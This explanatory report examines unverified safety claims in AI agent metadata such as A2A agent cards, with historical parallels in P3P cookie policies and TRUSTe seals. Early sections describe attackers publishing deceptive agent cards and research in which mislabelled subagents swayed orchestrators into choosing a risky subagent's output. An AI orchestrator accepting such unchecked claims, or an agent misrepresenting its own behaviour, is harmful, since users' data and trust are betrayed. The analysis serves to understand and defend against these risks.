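# Self-Reported Safety Claims by AI Agents and How They Can Be Checked

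## How agents declare their own safety and who relies on it

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as calling tools or other agents, to finish a task. Agents increasingly pass work to agents that other companies run. They choose among these agents by reading metadata, short machine-readable files in which a vendor describes what its agent does, how to reach it and sometimes how safe it is. Such a description is a self-declaration, a statement about one's own product or conduct that nobody else has checked. The relying party is the person, program or agent that acts on it. An inflated claim is a self-declaration that overstates the facts, whether deliberately, by mistake or through neglect.

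Suppose an accounting firm wants the overtime totals from 400 payroll files. It gives the job to an orchestrator, an agent that chooses other agents or tools and hands them parts of a task. The orchestrator fetches the metadata of a document-reading agent it has never used, reads that the agent is "read-only, audited, safe for personal data", and sends it the files. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes this procedure for the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents that Google released in April 2025. Under A2A, an agent describes itself in a JSON file called an agent card. An orchestrator fetches the card, parses it and decides whether to delegate, "all without human review".

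### From the vendor's file to the delegated task

Someone at the vendor types the payroll claim into the card's free-text description, because A2A has no field for audits or data protection. Nobody outside the company has to approve it. The vendor then puts the card at a standard address on its own web domain. Registering a domain costs little, and one of the two attackers in Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' threat model registers one and publishes a deceptive card from the first day.

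The orchestrator now needs the address, which may come from a user, a configuration file or a catalogue of agents. Ghumare (2026) notes in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that the protocol has no standard registry, so a company with many agents has to build or buy an index. The owner of that index decides whether to check a claim such as "audited".

When the orchestrator fetches the card, the encrypted web connection authenticates the domain. Software can then check that the mandatory fields are present and well formed. The phrase about payroll data passes this check because it is a valid string, whether or not it is true. Beyond this format check, the A2A specification gives no guidance on judging whether a card deserves trust.

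The card's text then enters the orchestrator's context window, the material a language model uses to produce its next output. A2A does not define what an agent's listed skills mean, so matching a task to an agent still requires, according to Ghumare, a model call or the client's own routing table. If a model does the matching, the word "audited" can make it more likely to choose the vendor's agent, even when the card names no auditor.

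Finally, the vendor's agent does the work on the vendor's machines and returns the totals. The accounting firm can check the arithmetic, but not whether the agent kept a copy of the payroll. Between the writing of the safety claim and the decision to use the agent, software verified a domain name and a file format, but nobody verified any part of the claim itself.

### Four kinds of claim

How serious this problem is depends on what the agent claims. Claims about identity, behaviour, process and ratings require different evidence, and some of that evidence is much easier for a relying party to get.

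Identity claims concern who runs an agent and which model or program it uses. A domain certificate confirms part of this in milliseconds. Tying the domain to a registered company takes more work, and establishing which program responds at that address is harder still. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, that it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run. Unchecked labels affect decisions. When Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels showing each subagent's model family in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, orchestrators obtained the response of a subagent with a risky goal nearly three times as often.

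"Read-only" and "does not retain data" are claims about behaviour. Either the agent's code, with proof that this code is what runs, or a record of what the agent did under test could confirm them. A relying party usually has neither before it delegates. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026), a proposal for an agent identity system, lists vendor-declared capabilities with no execution evidence among the main gaps in current infrastructure. Reading the metadata more carefully does not help much. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two people label real agent cards as benign, suspicious or malicious, they stated that the labels cover only the text, since a provider can publish a harmless card and misbehave once the work starts.

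A relying party that runs the tool on its own machines doesn't need to believe the claim, because it can deny the tool permission to write files or reach the network. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026), which maintains a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this for any property that has to hold, because a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The accounting firm can't do this because its files are no longer on its own machines.

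Process or governance claims describe what an organisation has done or keeps doing, such as commissioning an audit, complying with a law, or having a human review certain actions. The evidence is a document from somebody else, which the relying party can obtain if the issuer publishes it in a form software can check. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts a vendor writing "HIPAA Compliant" in plain text with an accredited issuer signing the same claim as a credential (HIPAA is the American law on the privacy of health records). With the credential, the relying party has to judge the issuer instead of the vendor, which is easier when a few issuers serve thousands of vendors. However, the credential shows only that the issuer was satisfied on some date and within some scope.

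Often the underlying records are also confidential. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre with British public funding, gives an example in *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*. A supplier's agent describes the supplier's production process, carbon footprint and finances to a manufacturer's agent, which cannot check any of it because the supplier will not disclose the records. Human auditors check such claims today, but they are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. CCTI hypothesises that cryptographic proofs could verify such claims without revealing the records.

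Ratings compress many facts into a score or a grade. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a design in which registries publish "trust cards" that can include a trust level, and a search service drops untrusted agents before it returns any candidates. A rating can thus determine whether an orchestrator finds an agent at all. To confirm a rating, a relying party would need the test results, the scoring method and some idea of who paid the rater, but it typically receives only the score. Ratings are also the hardest claims to show to be false, because "trust level: high" can't be checked against any particular fact unless the rater has published what "high" means.

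The payroll phrase contains a behaviour claim ("read-only"), a process claim ("audited") and a verdict ("safe for personal data") that resembles a rating but was not issued by any rater. The identity claim is the easiest of the four to confirm, but the firm's privacy depends on it least.

### What a digital signature proves

Engineers often respond to worries about agent metadata by proposing that vendors sign it. A digital signature cryptographically proves which key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. Under A2A, the vendor first rewrites the card in a canonical form, with fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that two programs holding the same card produce identical bytes. The vendor then signs those bytes with a private key. The relying party rebuilds the canonical form from the card it received and checks the signature against the matching public key. The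 check fails if anyone has altered even one character of the content.

A signature protects against someone substituting an agent's card. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, a client's only information about a remote agent is its card, so whoever substitutes the card can redirect calls to another host or list capabilities the real agent lacks. The encrypted connection protects the file only in transit, but a signature stays with the file and still works after a registry has copied it or a client has stored it on disk.

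How much a signature establishes depends on where the client gets the public key. AG2 describes a signature as binding the card to a key the client already trusts. But the signature block in an A2A card may include the key's web address, which may be on the vendor's own domain. If the client doesn't already know the vendor, fetching the key from that address shows only that the vendor has one. In Ghumare's account, the client first verifies the signature, then separately decides whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

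A claim signed with a well-known key can still be false. The vendor of the payroll agent could sign a statement that the agent was audited when it wasn't. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for programs that fetch data from the web, where cryptography can show that a weather report came from a particular site but not that the report is true. A signature does make it hard for the vendor to deny later that it made the claim, which helps a customer or regulator who wants to hold the vendor responsible.

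### Lies, mistakes and stale files

Suppose the document-reading agent writes to disk, contrary to its card. The vendor may have known this and published the claim to win business. A developer may have believed the agent was read-only and overlooked a library that saves temporary copies. Or the claim may have been true in March but become false in June, when an update added a caching feature and nobody edited the card. The accounting firm sees the same words and suffers the same harm in each case, so it cannot tell which happened.

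Lies and honest mistakes need different remedies. The prospect of exposure and loss can deter a lie, but it has little effect on a developer who sincerely believes the claim. Testing before publication catches honest mistakes. Precise definitions also help, since vendors can disagree in good faith about whether an agent that writes a temporary file is still "read-only". A law that punishes only vendors who knew a claim was false even gives them some reason not to test it.

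Safety claims can go out of date, so they need dates and links to versions. The trust cards in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* contain an expiry time for the agent's registration and a lifecycle status, and the search service discards expired and revoked entries. Expiry limits how old a claim can get, but it doesn't catch a change made the day after renewal. To catch that, the vendor would have to tie the claim to a specific version of the code and withdraw it whenever the code changes.

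### When inflating a claim pays

A simple model explains much of when vendors deliberately inflate safety claims. Let G be the vendor's gain from an inflated claim, p the chance that someone catches it, and L the resulting loss from fines, refunds and lost customers. The expected profit from inflating is G − pL, so deterrence requires p to exceed G/L.

Suppose a payroll vendor earns an extra $20,000 by falsely claiming to be "audited" and would lose $100,000 if exposed. The false claim is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20% (20,000/100,000). At 5%, the expected loss is $5,000, so the vendor comes out $15,000 ahead. Deterring it at that detection rate would require a loss from exposure of more than $400,000. At 30%, the expected loss is $30,000, so the vendor ends up $10,000 behind.

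Both p and L are harder to raise than the formula suggests. A vendor gets caught only if someone tests the agent, the test reveals the problem, and the finding reaches people who will act on it. If testers examine a quarter of all agents and their test finds the fault half the time, p is at most 12.5%, well below the threshold. Spot checks raise p and legal penalties raise L, but a vendor cannot lose more than it has. If a vendor has $15,000 in the bank and a domain it can abandon, its L is below its G, and even a 100% detection rate won't deter it, though the same rule may deter an established company.

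The model assumes that vendors make calculated decisions and know the detection rate, p. Real vendors have to guess p, so deterrence depends on their estimate of it. A few publicised cases might change that estimate more than a large, unpublicised testing programme would.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and adverse selection

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for an unverified claim that requires no resources to make and commits the speaker to nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the rough range in which the truth lies, and the report is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accordingly reject both the view that such talk generally works and the view that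 nobody should ever believe it.

Unverified claims in agent metadata should be fairly reliable about compatibility and poor about safety. A card that lists PDF as an accepted format is probably right, because a vendor gains little from attracting tasks that fail at once. A claim such as "safe for personal data" is less reliable, because a careless vendor wants a payroll job just as much as a careful one does, and the customer will not notice the failure.

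A costly signal is something observable that a party can choose to acquire at a cost. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that such a signal separates good parties from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. In his example, workers produce either 1 or 2 units, and employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. That education costs less productive workers y and more productive workers y/2. If y is between 1 and 2, the wage gain of 1 exceeds the cost only for the more productive workers, so only they get the education. Any vendor can write "audited" for free, so the word doesn't separate careful vendors from careless ones. A real audit costs money, but it doesn't separate them either if careless vendors pay the same fee and pass as easily. An audit is informative only if careless vendors must spend more to pass it.

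Adverse selection occurs when one side of a market cannot tell good from bad and the bad have more reason to take part. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this with used cars. Sellers know the quality of their cars but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, and owners of good cars keep them. In Akerlof's numerical example, the cars on offer at any given price have an average quality of half that price. Buyers who value quality one and a half times as highly as sellers would then pay only three quarters of the asking price, so no trade happens. A weakly checked badge creates a related problem because it attracts those who most need to look trustworthy. It also hurts vendors that paid for a genuine audit, since claiming to be audited earns them no more than it earns a liar. Akerlof counts the loss of honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty,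 in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

### What changes when software does the reading

This theory doesn't require computers, but automatic reading changes the quantities in it, starting with G. If each delegated task brings the payroll vendor $10, the $20,000 gain corresponds to 2,000 delegations, all based on one phrase typed once. At 20,000 delegations, G is $200,000, which is twice L, the loss from exposure, so deterrence fails at every value of p unless L grows with the number of customers misled. Orchestrators that run on the same model may also share its weaknesses, in which case wording that influences one will tend to influence the others.

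The effect on p may be larger. Suppose 2,000 people each read the claim before handing over their files, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it odd, asking the vendor for the audit report and complaining publicly when none arrives. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. That is far above the 20% threshold, without any action by an inspector. If these people are replaced by software that always accepts the phrase, the chance of detection from this source falls to zero.

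Software can check a signature or an expiry date more consistently than people can, and it can log every claim it acted on. But some claims can't be tested this way, and accepting some of those also removes the person who might have noticed a problem. According to the Model Context Protocol post, clients typically respond to a tool marked read-only by skipping the confirmation dialog. The post advises this only for servers the client has reason to trust, but adds that most clients treat installing a server as reason enough.

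## Machine-readable cookie policies that browsers believed (P3P)

Web browsers acted on unchecked self-declarations two decades before orchestrators did. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a standard machine-readable format for website privacy policies. A browser could compare a site's policy with the visitor's preferences and act on the result. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, adopted version 1.0 in April 2002. In its announcement, W3C (2002) named privacy advocates, data protection commissioners and e-commerce companies among the designers. Industry took part partly to avoid legislation, according to World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, a history of privacy self-regulation. Some privacy groups opposed P3P from the start because they feared it would keep privacy laws from passing.

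In practice P3P mattered mostly for cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser and gets back on later visits. First-party cookies come from the site the user is visiting, while third-party cookies come from other companies whose content appears on the page, such as advertising networks. A third-party cookie lets the company that set it recognise the same browser on every site that carries its content.

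### A policy in thirteen tokens

P3P had two policy formats. The full policy was an XML file covering all the data a site collected from its visitors. The compact policy summarised the part about cookies in a line of three- and four-character codes, or tokens. The server sent this line in an HTTP header, technical information that accompanies a web page and is normally hidden from users. Compact policies were optional, but a site that sent one also had to publish a full policy and make its compact statements "in good faith".

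Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006), in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification*, give this compact policy for a fictional company:

`NON DSP ADM DEV PSD IVDo OUR IND STP PHY PRE NAV UNI`

| Token | Subject | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NON | Access | Users cannot see the data the site holds about them |
| DSP | Disputes | The site has a procedure for privacy complaints |
| ADM | Purpose | Running the website |
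| DEV | Purpose | Research and development |
| PSD | Purpose | Decisions about a user whom the site does not identify, such as which advertisement to show |
| IVDo | Purpose | Decisions about an identified user, such as product recommendations; the "o" means that the user can opt out |
| OUR | Recipient | Only the site and companies acting for it receive the data |
| IND | Retention | The site keeps data indefinitely |
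| STP | Retention | The site keeps data only as long as the stated purpose requires |
| PHY | Data | Name, address or other physical contact details |
| PRE | Data | Tastes and interests |
| NAV | Data | Pages visited |
| UNI | Data | Login names and other unique identifiers |

The retention tokens IND and STP seem to contradict each other. In the full policy behind this line, the company keeps browsing records indefinitely (IND) but keeps names and identifiers only as long as it needs them (STP). The compact version lists both tokens without showing which data each applies to. The 2006 revision added brackets to separate the tokens for each group of data, but it never became a standard because too few implementers supported it.

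Engineers accepted this loss of detail so that the browser could judge a cookie quickly, before displaying the page. According to the minutes of a November 2002 workshop (W3C, 2002), Brooks Dobbs, who worked for the advertising company DoubleClick and later co-wrote the revision, asked what use performance was without accuracy. Dobbs also wondered whether a site had to declare that it collected health information if a visitor had merely looked at aspirin. Another participant reported that the compact policy was harder to keep current than the full one. Lorrie Cranor, a co-author of the standard, explained that a company had to change the compact policy server by server. So even a company that meant to be truthful could easily publish a wrong or outdated policy.

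### Internet Explorer's default rule

Microsoft built P3P into Internet Explorer 6 (IE6). Microsoft (2001) defined a cookie as "unsatisfactory" if, according to its compact policy, the site used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes without giving the user a choice. According to Microsoft's *TechNet Chat*, IE6 by default accepted third-party cookies with a satisfactory policy and blocked those with an unsatisfactory policy or none. It treated first-party cookies more leniently, deleting unsatisfactory ones at the end of the session and keeping those without a policy but sending them back only when the user visited that site directly.

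Blocking caused problems for companies that depended on third-party cookies. BetaNews' *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache* quotes internal documents from the internet provider AOL, whose testers found that IE 6 blocked cookies from AOL's banner advertisements and showed users error pages because the cookies had no P3P policy.

IE blocked cookies from an advertising network that tracked identified people and offered them no choice, whether the network posted an accurate policy or none at all. The network could get its cookies accepted by offering an opt-out and declaring it truthfully, and BetaNews expected that some companies would have to change their practices. But a false policy also got the cookies accepted, and it took only one line in a server's configuration. In the G − pL model, G was working cookies in almost every copy of IE, and pL was close to zero.

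### An absent token counted as a denial

A site could make a false claim in P3P just by leaving something out. Sites declared only what they did with data, and under the specification, omitting a purpose meant claiming not to use data for it. This convention is sensible for honest sites, which would otherwise have to deny a long list of practices one by one. It also gives regulators a claim to hold a site to.

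The convention became a problem when combined with another rule, which required browsers to ignore unrecognised tokens. Standards often include such a rule so that old software keeps working when a later version adds new terms. This rule was in the draft by August 2001, when Reagle (2001), who worked on P3P at W3C, wrote on a public mailing list that the approach seemed sound, but admitted being unfamiliar with the details of compact policies.

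If the site in the sample policy removed its opt-out, IVDo would become IVD. The site would then be using identifying information (PHY) to make decisions about individuals (IVD) without giving them a choice, which fits Microsoft's definition of unsatisfactory. If the site deleted those two tokens from its policy, the browser would no longer detect the unsatisfactory combination. A policy of pure gibberish would also pass, because the browser discards every word in it and is left with an empty policy, which amounts to a denial of every practice P3P can describe. Cranor explained the trick in IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010), saying that "if you don't say anything, then you don't say something unsatisfactory."

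An empty compact policy violated the specification, which required tokens on access, purpose, recipients, retention and data categories unless the site collected nothing identifiable. IE did not check for these tokens. Browsers were supposed to fetch the full policy when the compact one lacked information they needed, which might have made up for the missing tokens. But according to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) Standards Support Document*, IE downloaded the full policy only when a user asked to see it, and gave no warning if it was missing.

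### What 33,139 compact policies contained

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) measured how sites responded to these incentives. The study started with 52,156 addresses from the cache of Privacy Finder, a search engine that recorded P3P policies. It added the 3,417 holders of a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, the 100 most-visited websites, and 75 advertising networks that offered opt-out cookies. Removing duplicates left 55,636 addresses. A crawler visited all of them in August 2010 and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. Most of the addresses came from a cache of sites already known to have had such policies, so the results describe sites that used compact policies, not the web as a whole.

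Leon and colleagues did not try to find out what each site did with its data. They wrote scripts that looked for three types of error within the policy itself:

- *Invalid tokens*, which are not in the P3P vocabulary, appeared on 3,839 sites (11.6%).
- *Missing tokens* were the most common error, on 6,402 sites (19.3%). These policies lacked at least one of the five required kinds of statement.
- *Conflicting tokens* cannot all be true together. A site that declares telemarketing, for example, must also declare that it collects phone numbers. The most frequent conflict, on 3,977 sites (12.0%), involved sites that claimed to analyse individuals but declared no data that could identify anyone.

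Some policies had several errors, and 11,176 sites (34%) had at least one, including 134 with TRUSTe seals. This count leaves out 5,295 sites whose only fault was a harmless extra letter on one token. A few hosting companies heavily affect the count. Six domains accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies, and when Leon and colleagues counted domains instead of sites, the error rate fell to 24%.

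Only 21% of the sites had the full policy that the standard required, so the other 79% did not comply, regardless of their tokens. IE's default filter would have accepted 98% of the policies with errors and 99% of all 33,139 policies in the study. Only 381 policies would have led the browser to treat a cookie as unsatisfactory.

### Mistakes and workarounds

A filter might accept 99% of policies simply because the sites are well behaved, and many of the errors do look innocent. Web administrators swapped letters, writing OPT for OTP or TIA for TAI, and left out the spaces between tokens. Some used CUS, for "customise", which had been a token in early drafts of P3P. Microsoft's support document still lists CUS among the tokens IE accepts, and microsoft.com's policy included it. Administrators who also wrote a full policy were probably trying to comply. Among sites whose compact policies misused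 the token for decisions about individuals, 40% had a full policy, compared with about 7% of those with invalid or missing tokens.

Other policies are hard to explain as mistakes. Amazon's was just the string AMZN. Facebook's was HONK in 2009, and by 2010 it was DSP LAW, two valid tokens about disputes and legal remedies that give no information about data.

Thousands of sites had also copied their policies from the same few places. The policy CAO PSA OUR appeared 2,756 times, accounting for nearly a quarter of all the faulty policies. It contains no token for retention or for data categories. Leon and colleagues traced it to Microsoft's support website, which recommended it to developers whose own cookies IE was blocking when one page displayed another inside a frame. The developers had a real technical problem, since IE could treat content from their own server as third-party, but the recommended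 fix was a privacy statement that Microsoft had written without knowing anything about their sites.

An even more popular policy came from a 2002 post on the O'Reilly technology blog, which promised that it "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". It appeared on 4,360 sites, 13% of the total, and only 12 had a full P3P policy. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of these sites by hand. They could not find a human-readable privacy policy on half of them. Ten of the others had privacy policies that mentioned cookies, and all ten policies were inconsistent with the compact policy.

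An answer on a question-and-answer site gave a sample policy with a warning that administrators must describe their own practices truthfully. That sample did not appear in the data. Leon and colleagues attribute this to the warning, but there may be other reasons why few administrators used it.

The O'Reilly policy is the main reason to treat the 34% as a lower bound. Its tokens are all valid, with none missing or in conflict, so the scripts counted all 4,360 copies as free of errors. If all of them were false, the share of bad policies would rise from 34% to 47%. That is an extrapolation from a small sample, but the other manual checks also suggest that 34% is too low. Leon and colleagues examined these 30 sites by hand, along with 11 heavily visited sites with known errors. Only 19 of the 41 had enough material for a comparison, and all 19 showed discrepancies, 15 of them major.

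The video service Hulu was one of the 15. The scripts flagged its compact policy because of an apparent typing error. The policy also contained NID, the token for collecting nothing identifiable, although Hulu stated in its human-readable privacy policy that it might link cookies to personal information. The scripts missed this discrepancy because finding it required a person to read both documents.

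### The 2012 dispute with Google and Facebook

In February 2012 Microsoft accused Google of circumventing Internet Explorer's protections. Microsoft's *Google Bypassing User Privacy Settings* called on Google to honour P3P and offered IE 9 users a separate feature to block Google's tracking. Google's compact policy began "This is not a P3P policy!" and linked to an explanation. The blogger Nik Cubrilovic then found that Facebook did much the same. Cubrilovic's *Facebook and many other sites also bypass Internet Explorer privacy controls* (2012) reproduces a header that begins "Facebook does not have a P3P policy" and estimates that almost 500 of the 10,000 most popular sites sent invalid policies.

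A person would read either header as declining to make any privacy claim. IE discarded the English words as unrecognised tokens and treated what remained as a promise not to track anyone. Although both statements were true, they had the same effect on the browser as a false policy.

Rachel Whetstone, Google's head of communications, argued in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting* that P3P dated from 2002 and that nobody could practically comply with it while offering newer features, such as Facebook's "Like" buttons or signing in to other websites with a Google account. She added that Google had been open about its approach and that Leon and colleagues had found over 11,000 sites without valid policies, including Microsoft's msn.com and live.com. Cubrilovic quotes Facebook's explanation that W3C had suspended work on P3P years earlier and that the standard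 no longer reflected current technology.

These replies explain why the companies didn't post accurate policies, but not why they sent a P3P header at all. If they had sent none, IE would have blocked their third-party cookies by default. The link to an explanation helped few users, because browsers don't normally display headers. Whetstone's point about Microsoft was stronger, because Microsoft had known of the loophole and had itself published a policy for getting around the filter.

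### Strict validation, and why it could not establish truth

Microsoft later added a stricter check to IE 10 and 11, described in its *Strict P3P Validation*. A checkbox in the browser's advanced settings makes IE reject any compact policy with an undefined token. A test page offered the browser six third-party cookies. By default, IE blocked the two with no policy and accepted the two with a valid promise not to track and the two with undefined tokens. With the box ticked, it also rejected the two with undefined tokens. The option was off by default, so it protected only users who knew to turn it on.

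Even as a default, strict validation would have missed most of the errors from 2010. It stopped AMZN and Google's English sentence, but it would have accepted CAO PSA OUR and DSP LAW, which consist entirely of defined tokens. Only 3,839 of the 11,176 faulty sites had an invalid token, so it would have caught at most about a third of them. A check for missing and conflicting tokens would have caught the rest. Leon and colleagues expected such a check in IE to reduce the errors over time by giving companies a reason to fix them, but warned that errors harder to detect automatically might then increase. For example, a site could have switched to the O'Reilly policy in a minute, and Hulu could have corrected its typing error and passed with its false NID token in place.

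A syntax check can show that a policy with conflicting tokens is wrong somewhere, but it cannot show that a policy is true, because the browser receives only the header. Whether a company deletes its records or passes them on depends on what happens on its own servers. Cranor and colleagues state in the specification that P3P provides no technical mechanism for making sites follow their policies. In a 1999 passage that Microsoft quotes, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, likewise said that "Software can't solve this problem" and that a company that broke its privacy undertaking had committed fraud, which was a matter for the law.

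### Binding in principle

According to Leon and colleagues, regulators from several countries took the view in 2002 that a P3P policy legally binds the site that posts it and counts as a statement that consumers can be expected to rely on. Proving a breach could still be difficult, because a company could change its policy and deny posting the old one. W3C's *XML signed policy specification* (2003), a proposal for future work, would have had sites digitally sign their policies so that they could not later deny posting them.

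The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices and had already brought cases over deceptive privacy policies written for people. Leon and colleagues thought this authority probably covered machine-readable policies too, but as of 2010 the FTC had never used it that way. According to the World Privacy Forum, neither P3P nor any trade association offered a means of enforcement. Leon and colleagues concluded that companies had too little incentive to make their policies accurate, and that users could not rely on the policies unless regulators acted.

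The 2012 dispute drew some official attention. Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies* reported that Britain's privacy regulator had asked Google to explain its practice. The study by Leon and colleagues also became an exhibit in private litigation over Facebook's tracking. No other mainstream browser supported P3P by the time strict validation arrived. W3C retired the specification in August 2018.

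## Website trust seals and SSL/TLS certificates

P3P policies were statements that websites made about themselves. A website can also pay another company to vouch for it, and visitors often confuse the two ways of doing so. A trust seal is an image on a web page that tells visitors some company has found the site safe, secure or respectful of privacy. An SSL/TLS certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check whether it has reached the domain name in its address bar. (TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. SSL was its predecessor, and the name has stuck.)

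Certificate issuers add to the confusion by also giving out seals. Expedited Security's *SSL 'site seals' are even worse than you thought* (2020), a blog post by a company that sells certificates, explains that browsers show every issuer's certificates much the same way, so issuers supply an image to make their brand visible. Anyone can copy that image onto another site. The address bar is more reliable because the browser controls it and shows the result of its own check there.

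### What a TRUSTe seal promised

TRUSTe, the best-known seal company, started in 1997 as a non-profit. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes its founders as trustworthy companies that preferred private certification to the privacy regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed seal programmes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Members could display the seal, as eBay did on its registration page, if they paid up to $7,999 a year, published a privacy policy, certified their own practices and agreed to take part in TRUSTe's complaints process.

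People relied on trust seals when deciding whether to register with a site or buy from it. JD Supra quotes an FTC attorney who said that consumers "can't test the accuracy" of privacy claims, so they often rely on seals. TRUSTe's own terms and conditions, however, prohibited users from relying on its certifications. Merchants also had reason to want a seal. Edelman cites research on comparison-shopping sites in which merchants with seals charged higher prices without losing customers.

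### More bad sites with the seal than without

To check how reliable the seal was, Edelman used a separate measure of site behaviour from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested websites. The software gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that address received. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs it found and scan for spyware. Edelman combined these results with the seal companies' member lists and a list of about half a million popular sites from a large American internet provider. The table also includes BBBOnline, a rival programme.

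| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. By Bayes' rule, seeing the seal multiplies the odds that a site is untrustworthy by 38/17, or about 2.2. This raises the probability from 2.5%, the overall share of untrustworthy sites, to 5.4%. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, so seeing it justified only a little more caution.

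Other differences between the two groups might explain the gap. Popular sites might be both safer and more likely to seek a seal, and .com sites might differ from .org sites. When Edelman controlled for traffic and domain type, the negative association shrank by about a fifth but remained statistically significant. Sites with forms and downloads also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than simple pages. Among these sites alone, the association shrank by about a further third but was still significant, so complexity seems to explain only part of the gap.

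A harder problem is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a member sent or what its downloads did. One member, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and giving it one email address led to 485 messages a week. A site like that could comply with every TRUSTe rule. Edelman, who discloses a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users read a seal as a general sign of good practice. If so, the 5.4% measures how often users would be wrong to read the seal that way, not how often TRUSTe misapplied its own standard.

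TRUSTe sometimes failed by its own standards. After users complained about Gratis Internet, TRUSTe investigated in 2004 and cleared the company. A lawsuit by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

### TRUSTe's reply, and who applied

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that its process was rigorous. It said that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every site that succeeded had to change something first. TRUSTe also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy, and it cited its public termination of Gratis as proof that complaints led to sanctions. Edelman had named four dubious members. TRUSTe said that two had left the programme, one had appeared on the member list because of a database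 error, and the last would have to submit its software for a new certification.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that the two former members had held their seals for at least 8 and 13 months, and that some of the mistaken listings had stayed up for at least 17 months. Carolyn Hodge, commenting on TRUSTe's behalf below its post, acknowledged that some companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out.

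The 12% rejection rate offers only limited reassurance, because untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to apply for TRUSTe's seal. If every rejected applicant was untrustworthy, then out of 100 applicants TRUSTe turned away 12 untrustworthy sites and certified 88, of which 5.4%, or about 5, were also untrustworthy. About 17% of applicants would then have been untrustworthy, nearly seven times the rate among all sites. If instead every rejected applicant was trustworthy, the share among applicants would have been about 5%, still twice the general rate. Such adverse selection is to be expected with a weakly checked badge, because an unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses gains much more from a seal than a famous shop does.

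TRUSTe had little short-run reason to reject sites, since it earned a fee only from those it accepted. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own published reports, none had led it to require a member to change anything.

Edelman argues that sites can keep benefiting from the seal because visitors are slow to learn to ignore it. The first members were reputable, and later ones could profit from the trust those members had earned for the seal. The membership figures fit this explanation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% because it covers all members, not just those among the popular sites.) But Edelman had no test results from the earlier years and had to assume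 that sites that behaved badly in 2006 had always done so.

### The stricter seal

BBBOnline belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of local American business associations. To get its privacy seal, applicants had to join a local chapter, which had its own requirements, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data were untrustworthy, and Edelman treats this as a sign that closer checking works.

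The evidence that BBBOnline's members were better than average is thin. At the general rate of 2.5%, a group of 287 sites would contain about seven bad ones, and chance would produce three or fewer roughly 7% of the time. Edelman's regressions show no statistically significant advantage either. The data support the conclusion that TRUSTe's members were noticeably worse than average and BBBOnline's were not.

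Closer checking also limited the programme's size. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants for its privacy seal, reported only 631 certificates, and later closed the seal to new applicants. It checked the roughly 50,000 members of its separate "reliability" seal less closely, and they were somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal holders.

### A thousand reviews that did not happen

TRUSTe told the public that it re-examined every member each year. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, TRUSTe skipped that review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also required members to describe it in their privacy policies as an "independent, non-profit organization". After it became a for-profit company in July 2008, it kept recertifying members that had not updated this description, and some still displayed it in autumn 2013.

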